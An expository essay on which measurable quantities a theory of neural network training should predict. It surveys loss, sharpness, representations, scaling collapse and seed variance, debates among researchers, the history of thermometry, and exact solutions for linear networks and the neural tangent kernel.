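# Choosing What to Measure in Theories of Neural Network Training

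## What a training run is and what can be measured in it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. A computer runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps many thousands of times. Engineers found most of this recipe by trial and error, and no one can fully explain why it works so well. A theory of training would predict some measurable feature of the process. Because a computer can record everything that happens during training, the theorist first has to choose which feature to predict.

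### From examples to weights

The network is a function f(x; θ), where x is an input, such as an image or a piece of text, and θ is the list of all the weights. The function consists of layers of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function; the result is its activation. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The vector of a layer's activations for one input is the network's representation of that input at that layer.

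The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. For an example with correct answer y, one simple choice is the squared error, (y − f(x; θ))². Language models use the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next token (a word or a piece of one). Averaging the loss over the examples gives L(θ), a single number that depends on all the weights.

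Its gradient, ∇L(θ), has one entry per weight: the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay put. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The factor η, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move at each step. Take a network with one weight, f(x; θ) = θx, and one example, x = 2 and y = 6, so the right weight is 3. Starting from θ = 1, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With η = 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. With η = 0.3, the weight overshoots to 5.8 and the loss nearly doubles. Training a real network applies the same rule, or a refinement of it, to millions or billions of weights at once.

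Calculating the gradient over a whole dataset at every step would take too much compute, so in practice each step makes a noisy estimate of it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch. The initial weights are random too. The seed, which is the starting value of the random number generator, determines both these weights and the order of the data. Everything else the researcher sets beforehand, such as the learning rate, batch size, width or depth, is a hyperparameter.

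For example, one training run in Pythia, a family of openly released language models, takes 143,000 steps, each using a mini-batch of 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). That comes to about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text.

A network can reach a low loss by memorising its training examples, so researchers also compute the loss on examples held back from training, which is called the test loss. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, trained a small network on addition modulo 97, which works like addition on a clock face with 97 hours. There are 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. Half were used for training and half for the test, and only a network that has learned something about the rule will do well on the test half.

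### Nothing hidden, and still hard

A training run consists of a network, a dataset, a loss, and an update rule with its starting weights and hyperparameters. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers know the update rule exactly, because it is written in code, and can log every weight, activation and gradient at every step. Most complex systems are harder to observe. Meteorologists have to infer the state of the atmosphere from scattered instruments, and biologists have to guess at many of the reactions in a cell. Simon, Kunin and colleagues think a theory of training is hard to develop because the process is complex. The update rule is nonlinear and couples all the weights to one another, and nobody has found a simple way to characterise the structure of the data. They call the theory they hope for learning mechanics,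 after the branch of physics.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of complex systems but are less optimistic, suggesting that some of the opacity of training may be irreducible. Weather forecasts fail partly because small errors in the measured starting state grow. Training has no such measurement error, since the learning algorithm is an exact description of the dynamics, yet it is still hard to predict even roughly what a given choice will do without running the training. They cite older experiments in which changing only the parameters of the distribution used to draw the initial weights determined whether a network learned at all. They also stress the feedback in training, where each weight's next step depends on the gradient, which depends on all the current weights and so changes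 with every step.

The argument is strong against predicting a run weight by weight but much weaker against predicting anything coarser. Stein and Raidl grant this with an example from ecology. A model that follows every hunt may have no usable solution, but the Lotka–Volterra equations describe well enough how predator and prey populations rise and fall.

Single weights are a poor target for a theory of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to some step, copied it, changed the copy very slightly, and continued training both with identical mini-batches and no other randomness. Changing as little as one weight early in training reliably led the two networks to different solutions, though they performed similarly. The loss rose and then fell along the straight line between their final sets of weights. The same small change later in training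 had no such effect. The value at any one position also means little by itself, because swapping two neurons within a layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged.

Most theorists therefore choose summaries as their targets. Here, an observable is any number that a stated procedure computes from a training run or a trained network. A macroscopic observable, such as the average loss, summarises many weights, activations or examples.

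A few summary quantities may still not explain much about a network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights that are hard to compress because they store facts about a complicated world. Writing for neuroscientists, they warned against comparing the brain to a gas. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and the effects of their past states fade quickly, whereas brain cells differ from one another and keep lasting traces of their past. Trained weights also keep traces of their history, so the warning partly applies to them. But it is mainly a reason to doubt that what a trained network has learned can be described briefly. Lillicrap and Kording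 considered the learning rule compact, and a theory could predict the average loss of a run without reproducing any of the facts that the network has stored.

### Five families of observables

New observables are easy to invent, but the ones in use fall roughly into five families, according to what a researcher needs in order to compute them.

Measures of performance, such as training loss, test loss and accuracy (the share of correct answers), require only the network's outputs and the right answers. People building networks care about these numbers most, but they are coarse. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog, gives the example of a bump in a language model's training loss. Either a mini-batch of gibberish or the emergence of a new ability can cause such a bump, and nobody can tell which from the curve alone. Recording a separate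 loss for each example gives a finer view but produces many more numbers.

The shape of the loss describes how the loss would change if the weights were slightly different. The loss can be treated as a height above the space of all possible weights, with the current network as one point on that landscape. The best-known measure of the shape around that point is sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). It is how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. In the one-weight example above, sharpness is the second derivative, 8. The ridge that Kwok and colleagues found between two networks is another observable of this kind.

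Weights and gradients can be read directly from the training program's memory. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) lists a typical set of gradient measurements: the length of the whole vector, the length of each layer's part, and the largest and average entries. These take little extra computation, since training computes the gradient anyway. Common measurements for weights are their overall size and the singular values of each layer's weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

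Measuring representations requires a fixed set of inputs to feed through the network. In a well-trained classifier, for instance, the last hidden layer's vectors for pictures of the same class, such as cats or dogs, often cluster tightly around their average, with all the class averages equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse, and one way to measure it is by the spread of the vectors within a class.

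Properties of the data can be measured before training begins, without a network. In ordinary text, for example, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank among the most common words, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The dataset is part of a training run, so the exponent of this law counts as an observable.

These categories overlap. Truong computed twenty measures from each checkpoint, a saved copy of a network partway through training, and grouped one of them, how undecided the network's answers are, with the measures of representations. One could as easily group it with the measures of performance, and the choice matters little.

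### Records and regularities

A loss curve records what happened in one run, with one seed, one architecture and one dataset. A regularity is a relation between observables that recurs when such details change. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) draws a similar, well-known distinction in the philosophy of science, using the melting point of lead, about 327 °C, as an example. Repeated thermometer readings on the same sample vary with the instrument, how someone applies and reads it, and other passing circumstances. Researchers infer the melting point from these readings, though it need not equal any of them. A theory of molecular structure can account for the melting point, but no single theory could account for every reading.

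The comparison with training is good but not perfect. Thermometer readings scatter around one true value because of error, whereas ten loss curves from ten seeds are all exact, and they differ because the networks differ. Their average is therefore not automatically the thing to explain, and someone has to show that the spread is small or follows a pattern of its own. The record of a training run also depends on which numbers somebody decides to log. This is a literal case of a view for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) cites the philosopher Longino, that researchers' theories and values already shape data through what they select.

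Repeated runs of language models are expensive and therefore rare. Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 runs to the five existing Pythia runs at the sizes they studied, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with 154 checkpoints per run. At a given size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests followed much the same course for almost every seed. Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, clearly departed from this pattern, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. Someone who had trained only one of those two could have measured it accurately and still been misled about how runs of that size usually go.

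The individual answers behind those accuracies were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs question by question using Cohen's kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. On two of the tests, kappa settled at around 0.5. So networks that differ only in their seed get about the same number of questions right but disagree on many of the answers. All fifty runs used the same kind of network and the same collection of text, so the result covers only changes of seed and size.

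Whole loss curves can also be regular when suitably rescaled. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks of different sizes, each trained for the length that makes the best use of its computing budget. When each curve is rescaled so that its total computation and final loss both equal 1, the curves fall on top of one another. This rescaling forces the curves to meet at the end, but they also agree earlier in training. If the learning rate decreases during training, the remaining gaps between sizes are smaller than the gaps between seeds at a single size. The curves no longer match when hyperparameters are poorly adjusted for network size. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports the same pattern in a family of language models. In one large run, departures from the common curve exposed a numerical fault, which could then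 be repaired sooner.

Without the rescaling, there would have been little to see. Simon and colleagues warn that most macroscopic statistics obey no simple law, or appear not to until someone plots them against the right quantity. This is encouraging but also a little dangerous, since a researcher who tries enough plots will eventually find one with an apparent pattern.

A relation can also hold within runs and fail between them. Truong disturbed training at many checkpoints by tripling the weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, for 200 steps. He then measured the effect on test loss 500 steps after the checkpoint, compared with an undisturbed copy. The effect was highly repeatable. Fifteen measurements of weights, representations and gradients helped to predict how it varied within a run, beyond what the loss and the overall size of the weights could predict. Truong then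 used the same fifteen measurements to match a checkpoint with one from a different run that would respond similarly. They seemed to improve the matching by 16.1%, but 30% of the control trials, which shuffled the extra information between runs, did as well or better. The experiment covered only one tiny network on one task, but it would have looked like a success if it had tested prediction only within runs.

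A training run offers unlimited numbers to measure, so theorists have to decide which ones to predict and how to tell whether they chose well. *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics* rules out a simple theory of everything in a run, because there are too many variables, and recommends questions narrow enough to answer. Liu (2026), in *Physics of AI – How to Begin*, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in choosing such questions, since a researcher must know what to measure to notice a phenomenon, but must have a phenomenon in mind to know what to measure. Liu advises starting somewhere, then changing the seed, the model and the data to see whether the phenomenon persists. This test weeds out accidents, but it cannot determine by itself what to predict. For example, the number of weights in a network is the same for every seed, but predicting it is of little interest. The model's individual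 answers do change with the seed, yet they are what its users get.

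## Proposals for what a theory should predict, and the reasons given

Researchers disagree about which observables a theory should predict, largely because they want different things from a theory. Some look for the quantities most likely to obey laws, whatever those quantities are. Others start with what people need to know about a model, such as whether it will repeat private text from its training data, and hope to find laws that govern it. One can also argue for measuring more before trying to build a theory.

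### Averages that might obey laws

Simon and colleagues call their programme learning mechanics because they see training as a kind of motion. The current weights are a point in the space of all possible weights, and the gradient moves that point much as a force moves a body. They hope to predict macroscopic observables of this motion without tracking individual weights, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

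They also want predictions for the typical case. Classical learning theory mostly offered guarantees, such as an upper limit on how badly a model can do on new examples. A guarantee has to cover the worst case, so it can be correct but far from what usually happens. Neural networks do much better on new examples than these guarantees can explain. An average-case theory doesn't provide a guarantee, but it predicts a number that an experiment can confirm or contradict.

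Simon and colleagues list seven properties that the theory should have. It should be fundamental, starting from the update rule, and researchers should eventually derive any assumptions they make along the way. It should be mathematical, with exact statements about quantities, and predictive, so that researchers can check each claim with simple, repeatable measurements. It should be comprehensive, covering the course of training, the representations and the final weights together, but without every detail, since a complete account would be as large as what it describes. It should be intuitive, relying more on simple ideas than on difficult techniques. It should be useful, by reducing hyperparameter tuning, helping people design datasets and giving safety research a firmer basis. It should also be humble, with clear limits on where it applies.

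No existing theory has all seven. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that give a model's loss from its size and its amount of data, are predictive, but nobody can yet derive their exponents for realistic networks. Exact solutions are fundamental, but they apply to networks simpler than the ones people use. Humility is also hard to apply. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to break down for many small or specially built networks, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture of the realistic ones. But most academics can only afford to test small networks, so a theorist could always blame a failed prediction on size unless someone had stated the theory's limits beforehand.

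The main argument for macroscopic observables is that the laws found so far are about them. One example, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2024, relates the weight matrix of a trained network's first layer, W₁, to the way the output f responds to the input x:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over x of ∇ₓf (∇ₓf)ᵀ

The left side describes which input directions the first layer amplifies. The right side describes the directions in which a small change to the input changes the output most, averaged over the data. The chain rule guarantees part of the match, because ∇ₓf equals W₁ᵀ times another vector, so a direction that the first layer maps to zero contributes nothing to either side. It does not guarantee that the two sides are proportional in the remaining directions. That proportionality is only approximate, but it often predicts the leading directions very well, and theorists have only partly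 explained it.

Examples like this show that some macroscopic observables obey simple laws, but not that such observables are common. Simon and colleagues collected cases that had worked, and they admit that most macroscopic statistics obey no simple law. Theorists can therefore narrow their search to macroscopic observables, but they still have to find which of these obey simple laws.

### What the averages leave out

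Even a complete theory of averages would not describe what any particular network has learned. It might predict a language model's loss to three decimal places without showing how the model adds two numbers, and it would be little help in auditing the model for dangerous behaviour. On this view, learning mechanics could become a theory of some important aspects of deep learning, a narrower goal than the paper's title implies. Sceptics add that it has had little practical use so far, apart from rules for transferring training settings from small networks to large ones.

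Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify features and circuits inside a trained network. Features are often directions in a layer's activations that correspond to something recognisable, and circuits are groups of components that together carry out part of a computation. These mechanisms can matter for behaviour that an average hides. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, who trained hundreds of small models and found that particular patterns of attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier words, were associated with particular behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. A test loss computed on familiar inputs could easily miss such a difference.

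Mechanisms are awkward observables, though, and some have misled researchers. Researchers once hoped that neurons responding to only one class of input would explain how a network works, but later experiments found that these neurons harmed performance and were left over from early training. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, find plausible ones even in untrained networks with random weights. The level of description also matters. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the overall mechanisms stayed much the same while the neurons involved kept changing. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is made at the wrong level, because it describes a detail of one network.

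Simon and colleagues accept that their theory alone could not answer questions about meaning, and reply that deep learning needs several levels of description. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. In a 2026 interview with Imbue, an AI company that supports the work, Simon said that it is very difficult to explain cognition from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. Another reason to divide the work this way is that a mathematical theory will struggle to describe what a network has learned when it does a task such as telling cats from dogs by their pixels. Nobody can write down a formula for that task, which is why people train networks to do it.

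This reply is a good defence of the programme, but it does not answer the objection about scope. Physics supports biology because scientists have worked out many of the links between them in detail, while most of the links in deep learning have yet to be worked out. For example, Simon and colleagues suggest that a theory of training could establish when features correspond to directions in the activations, as much interpretability work assumes they do. Interpretability has so far done more to help theory, since the mechanisms its researchers discovered have already given theorists problems to work on.

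### What people need to know about a model

Biderman and colleagues start from the behaviour that people care about. They think AI developers work much like film-makers who "fix it in post", leaving a problem on set and correcting it after shooting. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before. They argue that a science of AI would explain how training produced the bias.

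Biderman and colleagues take their standards from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. A good theory should make accurate predictions, contain no contradictions, fit with other accepted theories, explain more than the facts that prompted it, rest on few independent assumptions and lead researchers to things they had not noticed. (Kuhn counted five criteria in 1977, treating the two kinds of consistency as one.) They say it makes little sense to judge most AI research by these criteria, because it was never meant to produce such theories. It describes models in great detail after training but rarely predicts anything about them beforehand. They contrast this with Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. The moth was found more than four decades later.

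Forecasts of the loss already come fairly close to this standard. Biderman and colleagues also want forecasts of capabilities, biases and memorisation, and they state some of these problems quite precisely. For example, a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession in proportion to official employment figures needs to know what share of the training pictures should show women. Using the target share in the training pictures does not produce that share in the output, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

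Another open problem is to predict which passages a large model will memorise word for word, given the dataset and its order but without training the full model. Biderman and others tried this in 2023, using smaller models and early checkpoints of the large one. The checkpoints gave better forecasts, but neither method was good enough. Researchers have made more progress on the simpler question of whether a model is more likely to memorise text that comes late in training. The team that built the Pythia models predicted this effect before testing for it. The first experiments did not find it, but later studies with better methods did. A null result can therefore come from either a wrong hypothesis or a poor method of measurement.

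Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by three abilities, listed from easiest to hardest. The first is to predict a property from the training set-up, preferably before the run begins. The second is to intervene by noticing that a run is going wrong and redirecting it. The third is to design, which means choosing the properties first and then building a procedure that reliably produces them. Having all three would not prove understanding, since someone could predict by fitting a curve to old runs, or find a good design by trying enough of them, without knowing why either worked.

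A researcher who averages a result over several seeds treats the differences between seeds as noise, and so does a theory that predicts only the average. This is often reasonable for the loss, but it may be a bad mistake for rare and dangerous behaviour, because a developer releases one model and not the average of ten. A theory could also predict the spread between seeds, but the spread would have to be one of its observables from the start.

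A definition can leave a similar choice unstated. Data attribution is the attempt to find which training examples are most responsible for something a model does. Examples that come later in training have more influence, so the answer depends on whether one keeps the order of the actual run or imagines reshuffling the data and training again, two cases that researchers often confuse.

The argument from need also has a weakness, because needing a law is no evidence that one exists. How often an image generator draws women might depend on so many details of the data that no simple rule could predict it. Simon and colleagues at least start from quantities that have already shown some regularity.

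### Measuring before there is a theory

Liu (2025), in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, considers it premature to talk about a Newtonian mechanics of AI. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, Kepler found laws in the records, and Newton explained the laws. Liu puts AI research mostly at Tycho's stage, and thinks it does even that poorly, because most people record only a few measures of performance. Liu partly blames publishing. A finding that does not improve performance has to hold in many settings or be very surprising to become a paper, so researchers discard most of the oddities they see, as Liu admits to having done.

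Simon and colleagues cite a similar history, in which Kepler, Boyle, Ohm and others found laws before anyone could explain them. The disagreement is mainly about how many such laws deep learning already has. Liu advises taking a toy model small enough to run on an ordinary computer and measuring it in as many ways as possible. Researchers usually drop a toy model as soon as it gives the result they hoped for, but Liu would have them keep playing with it.

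Researchers need observables to find phenomena, but they also need phenomena to know which observables to choose. *Physics of AI* suggests several ways to start. One is to turn a vague idea into a number. Liu, for instance, counted non-linear neurons to capture one aspect of feature learning, the process by which a network's representations adapt to its data. Another is to reproduce a known phenomenon and watch for others. People studying grokking, in which a network does well on test examples only long after it has fitted the training examples, noticed sudden spikes in the loss, which researchers then studied separately. Researchers can also log the usual observables while training on real data, or invent simple data, imagine how a model should handle it, and check. Each new phenomenon suggests new observables, which can reveal further phenomena.

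Liu (2026), in *When should I use physics of AI?*, describes the long-term aim as learning a function from configurations, such as architectures and hyperparameters, to the measurements they produce. At the lowest level, people record only performance and tune blindly. At higher levels, they measure more, run controlled experiments to learn the function's shape, and finally invert the function to find the configuration that gives a desired result. That last step is close to what Biderman and colleagues call design.

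Physicists once faced the same circular problem with temperature, as Granados Mateo (2026) recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, drawing on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang. Two thermometers containing different liquids can both be marked at the freezing and boiling points of water, with equal degrees between the marks, and can still disagree between those points. Lecture notes on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, give an example in which mercury reads 50 °C, alcohol 44 °C and water 26 °C. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, one would already need to know the temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that theory can't resolve this, because nobody can apply a law about temperature to real objects before choosing a way to measure it.

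Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century authority on thermometers, tried to avoid this problem by mixing hot and cold water and calculating how warm the mixture should be. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees on his scale, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton, who held a different theory of heat, said that such mixtures were of little use until someone had established whether it does.

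In 1847 the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault published results from a more modest test that needed no theory of heat. He checked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied details that should not matter. He varied the glass in mercury thermometers. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 °C and one made with another read 354 °C. He also varied the density of the air in air thermometers, which infer temperature from the pressure of enclosed air. Two of these stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 °C, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures.

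He had not proved that air thermometers show the true temperature. A thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at around 320 °C. If both types had passed his test, agreement among thermometers of the same type could not have shown which type to trust. His air thermometer also contained mercury thermometers, which he used to correct for the air in some thin tubes, where the mercury thermometers' errors made little difference. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, in which scientists use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, which then corrects the first. Later physicists connected the gas thermometer to a thermodynamic definition of temperature.

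The example applies only partly to neural networks. Sharpness has an exact mathematical definition, so the question is whether it is worth knowing. Feature learning, memorisation and ability are more like temperature, because people had the idea of each before they had a way to measure it, and different methods can give different answers. Regnault's test is a good start for these. A researcher can change the sample of inputs or the wording of the test questions, for example, and check whether the result stays the same. This tests the measurement of a single network, not whether networks trained from different seeds give similar values.

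### A good fit is not enough

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, show that an observable can be reliable but useless by inventing one, the number of a network's weights that are prime after rounding. In examples from the literature, this number tracks test performance through grokking and through double descent, where the test loss falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. But the pattern was found by looking at existing results, and a training method that discouraged prime weights would not be useful, even though one could invent an explanation involving hidden arithmetic in the data.

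Jeffares and van der Schaar call this a narrow ad hoc hypothesis, after Karl Popper's criticism of explanations added to save a theory. They also describe the opposite failure, a complete record of every activation, gradient and update in a run. Such a record would account perfectly for everything that happened, but nobody would learn anything general about training from it.

They mainly criticize the large literature on phenomena that rarely appear in practice. By June 2025 the papers that introduced grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis had 7,272 citations between them. Yet grokking occurs mostly on small artificial datasets, and standard precautions against overfitting tend to remove double descent. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone, but the original way of finding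 the smaller network requires training the large one first. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, no longer thinks people should work on it as a research area, though he still sees lessons in it for how to do science.

Jeffares and van der Schaar think such phenomena deserve study where they help refine a broad theory. Double descent did this. Statisticians had long taught that once a model is large enough to overfit, making it larger only worsens its performance on new data. Double descent showed that this can be wrong, which matters to anyone deciding how large a network to train.

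Liu would let researchers study a phenomenon without having a use in mind. Jeffares and van der Schaar answer this kind of objection by saying that most people in the field want their work to be useful eventually, and that a rough guess about usefulness is better than none. The two positions fit different stages of research. Recording an oddity in a toy model takes an afternoon, and it would be a pity to demand a justification for that. Asking for one is more reasonable when thousands of papers study the same oddity.

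### Five tests for an observable

Taken together, these arguments suggest five tests that an observable should pass before anyone builds a theory around it.

1. It has an unambiguous definition. Two people who follow the stated procedure on the same network should get nearly the same number, even if they differ in details that ought not to matter. Data attribution fails this test until someone says whether the order of the data is fixed.

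2. Researchers can afford to measure it at scale. Training computes the loss anyway, so it is almost free. The Hessian of a network with a billion weights has a billion billion entries, and sharpness is a practical observable only because there are ways to estimate the largest eigenvalue without writing out the matrix. A quantity that requires retraining the network hundreds of times may be fine for a toy model, but nobody will check it on a frontier model.

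3. It takes part in a relation that recurs across runs. A researcher should say in advance which changes the relation ought to survive, such as a new seed, architecture or dataset, and report the spread as well as the average.

4. It helps to predict cases that nobody has seen yet. The prediction has to come before the result, and it should beat a simple alternative, such as extending the loss curve. The count of prime weights has never passed a test like this.

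5. It is useful for intervention. An observable may follow a network's behaviour closely without being a handle on it, just as cooling the bulb of a thermometer does not cool the room. The way to find out is to change the observable deliberately and see whether the behaviour changes too.

Some of the tests matter more than others. An observable that fails either of the first two is hard to study. Failing the last is less serious, since Kepler's laws were worth having even though they gave nobody the power to move a planet. The last test matters more when the goal is to make models safer or cheaper to train. None of the five tests establishes whether an observable is important. The number of weights in a network could pass them all, but the engineer chose that number, which leaves a theory nothing to predict.

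## Exactly solvable models and the few numbers that describe them

An observable that passes these tests may still not be enough to predict its own future values. For example, forecasting a network's loss usually requires knowing more than its current loss. Theorists can find out what else is needed by simplifying a network until they can solve its training equations exactly. The solution then contains a closed set of numbers, meaning that their present values, together with fixed facts such as the data and the learning rate, determine their later values, whatever the individual weights are.

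### Linear networks learn one mode at a time

The simplest useful example is a two-layer network with no nonlinear function in its neurons. It computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weight matrices. The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it changes how the network learns because the gradient for each layer depends on the other layer's weights. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how such a network trains.

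The analysis starts from the matrix of correlations between the inputs and the correct outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two are linked. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

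Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, that the learning rate is very small, and that the initial weights keep the modes from interfering with one another. Two numbers then describe each mode: its strength p in the first layer and its strength q in the second. The network as a whole has the mode with strength a = pq, and gradient descent changes p and q as follows:

τ dp/dt = q(s − a)

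τ dq/dt = p(s − a)

Here t counts passes through the data, and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. If p and q start equal and positive, they stay equal, and the product rule gives an equation for a alone:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is small it grows in proportion to its own size, and later it levels off at s. The time it takes to climb from a small starting value a₀ to half of s is

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

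With a₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 4 is half learned at about 1.04τ, when a mode with s = 1 is still below 1% of its final strength. The weaker mode is half learned at about 3.45τ. In a network with just these two modes, the loss (here the sum of (s − a)² over the modes) falls from about 17 to just under 1 by 1.5τ. It is still about 0.9 at 2τ, so most of the remaining drop comes later.

The same example shows why the loss is not a closed set by itself. A network with mode strengths 4 and 0.001 and a network with strengths 3 and 1 both have a loss of about 1, but the second network's loss is falling about 3,000 times as fast. The loss alone therefore can't predict how training will continue, but the two mode strengths can.

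Saxe and colleagues tested how much their formula's accuracy depends on their special starting weights. When they trained linear networks from small random weights, which let the modes compete, the formula still approximated the learning curves well. It also did reasonably well for a nonlinear (tanh) network on the same artificial task, which had 32 items arranged in a family tree, though they cautioned that this agreement probably depends on the task. Later researchers have extended the method. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), for example, uses modules built from linear networks to analyse networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero.

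### Quantities that training conserves

If p and q start out unequal, the value of a is no longer enough to predict how a will change. We also need D = p² − q², which stays constant because the equations above give p² and q² the same rate of change, 2a(s − a)/τ.

A symmetry explains this. Doubling p and halving q changes neither their product nor the loss. The gradient has no component in a direction where the loss is flat, so training never moves the weights that way. Saxe and colleagues invoke Noether's theorem, which in physics connects symmetries with conserved quantities such as energy and momentum.

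The same argument works for whole layers. In a linear network of any depth, one can multiply layer l by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer. The corresponding conserved quantity is

W_l W_lᵀ − W_(l+1)ᵀ W_(l+1)

This quantity stays constant for any dataset, however the inputs are correlated. ReLU networks have a smaller symmetry, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. For each neuron, training therefore conserves the sum of its squared incoming weights (including any bias, a constant added to its input) minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

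D is conserved exactly only when training steps are infinitely small. In the one-mode example, a finite step multiplies D by 1 − η²(s − a)². With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a gap s − a of 1, D shrinks by 0.01% per step, which can add up over a long run. Weight decay also shrinks D.

A conserved quantity makes a dull target, since its forecast is always "no change". But it can be a necessary part of the closed set. For any D, the mode strength obeys

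τ da/dt = √(D² + 4a²) (s − a)

When D = 0 and a is positive, this reduces to the earlier equation. When D = 20 and a starts near zero, the modes with s = 4 and s = 1 both reach half strength at about 0.035τ, and the long wait between them disappears. So two networks with the same data and the same initial output can learn differently because they have different values of D, which training hardly changes.

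### The neural tangent kernel

When D = 20, the larger factor p grows by only about 2% while the network learns the stronger mode. The network behaves almost as if p were constant and its output were linear in q. Theorists can apply the same approximation to any network by keeping only the first-order effect of a change in the weights:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the list of initial weights and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. This linearised network is linear in its weights but can still be a complicated function of its input. One function of two inputs, the neural tangent kernel, governs how it trains:

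K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel measures how much a training step on x′ shifts the output for x. In the one-weight network used earlier, f = θx, the gradient is x, so K(2, 2) = 4. Each training step multiplies the error by 1 − 2ηK, which is 0.6 at a learning rate of 0.05, so the squared-error loss fell from 16 to 5.76. With n training examples, K becomes an n × n matrix. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of errors across the examples, and a step multiplies that pattern by 1 − 2ηλ/n, where λ is the eigenvalue. The patterns don't interact, so they form a closed set, but that set isn't always small.

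Eigenvalues can also predict the test error. For this purpose theorists compute them over the whole distribution of inputs instead of only the training examples, and split the target function into the matching components. Between 2020 and 2023 several groups derived versions of the following result. A network trained until it fits its examples learns a share ℓᵢ of component i:

ℓᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

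The number κ is set by the condition that all the shares add up to n. In effect, n examples provide n units of learning, and components with large eigenvalues take most of them. The average test error is then

n / (n − Σℓᵢ²) × (Σ(1 − ℓᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²)

where vᵢ is the size of the target's i-th component and σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers.

For example, with 20 noise-free training examples and a kernel that has ten eigenvalues of 1 and a thousand of 0.001, κ is about 0.09. The network then learns 92% of each strong component but only 1% of each weak one. If the target is a single strong component of size 1, the predicted test error is about 0.01. If it is a single weak component of the same size, the predicted error is 1.7, which is worse than always answering zero. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which this kind of theory closely predicts the measured test performance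 of networks.

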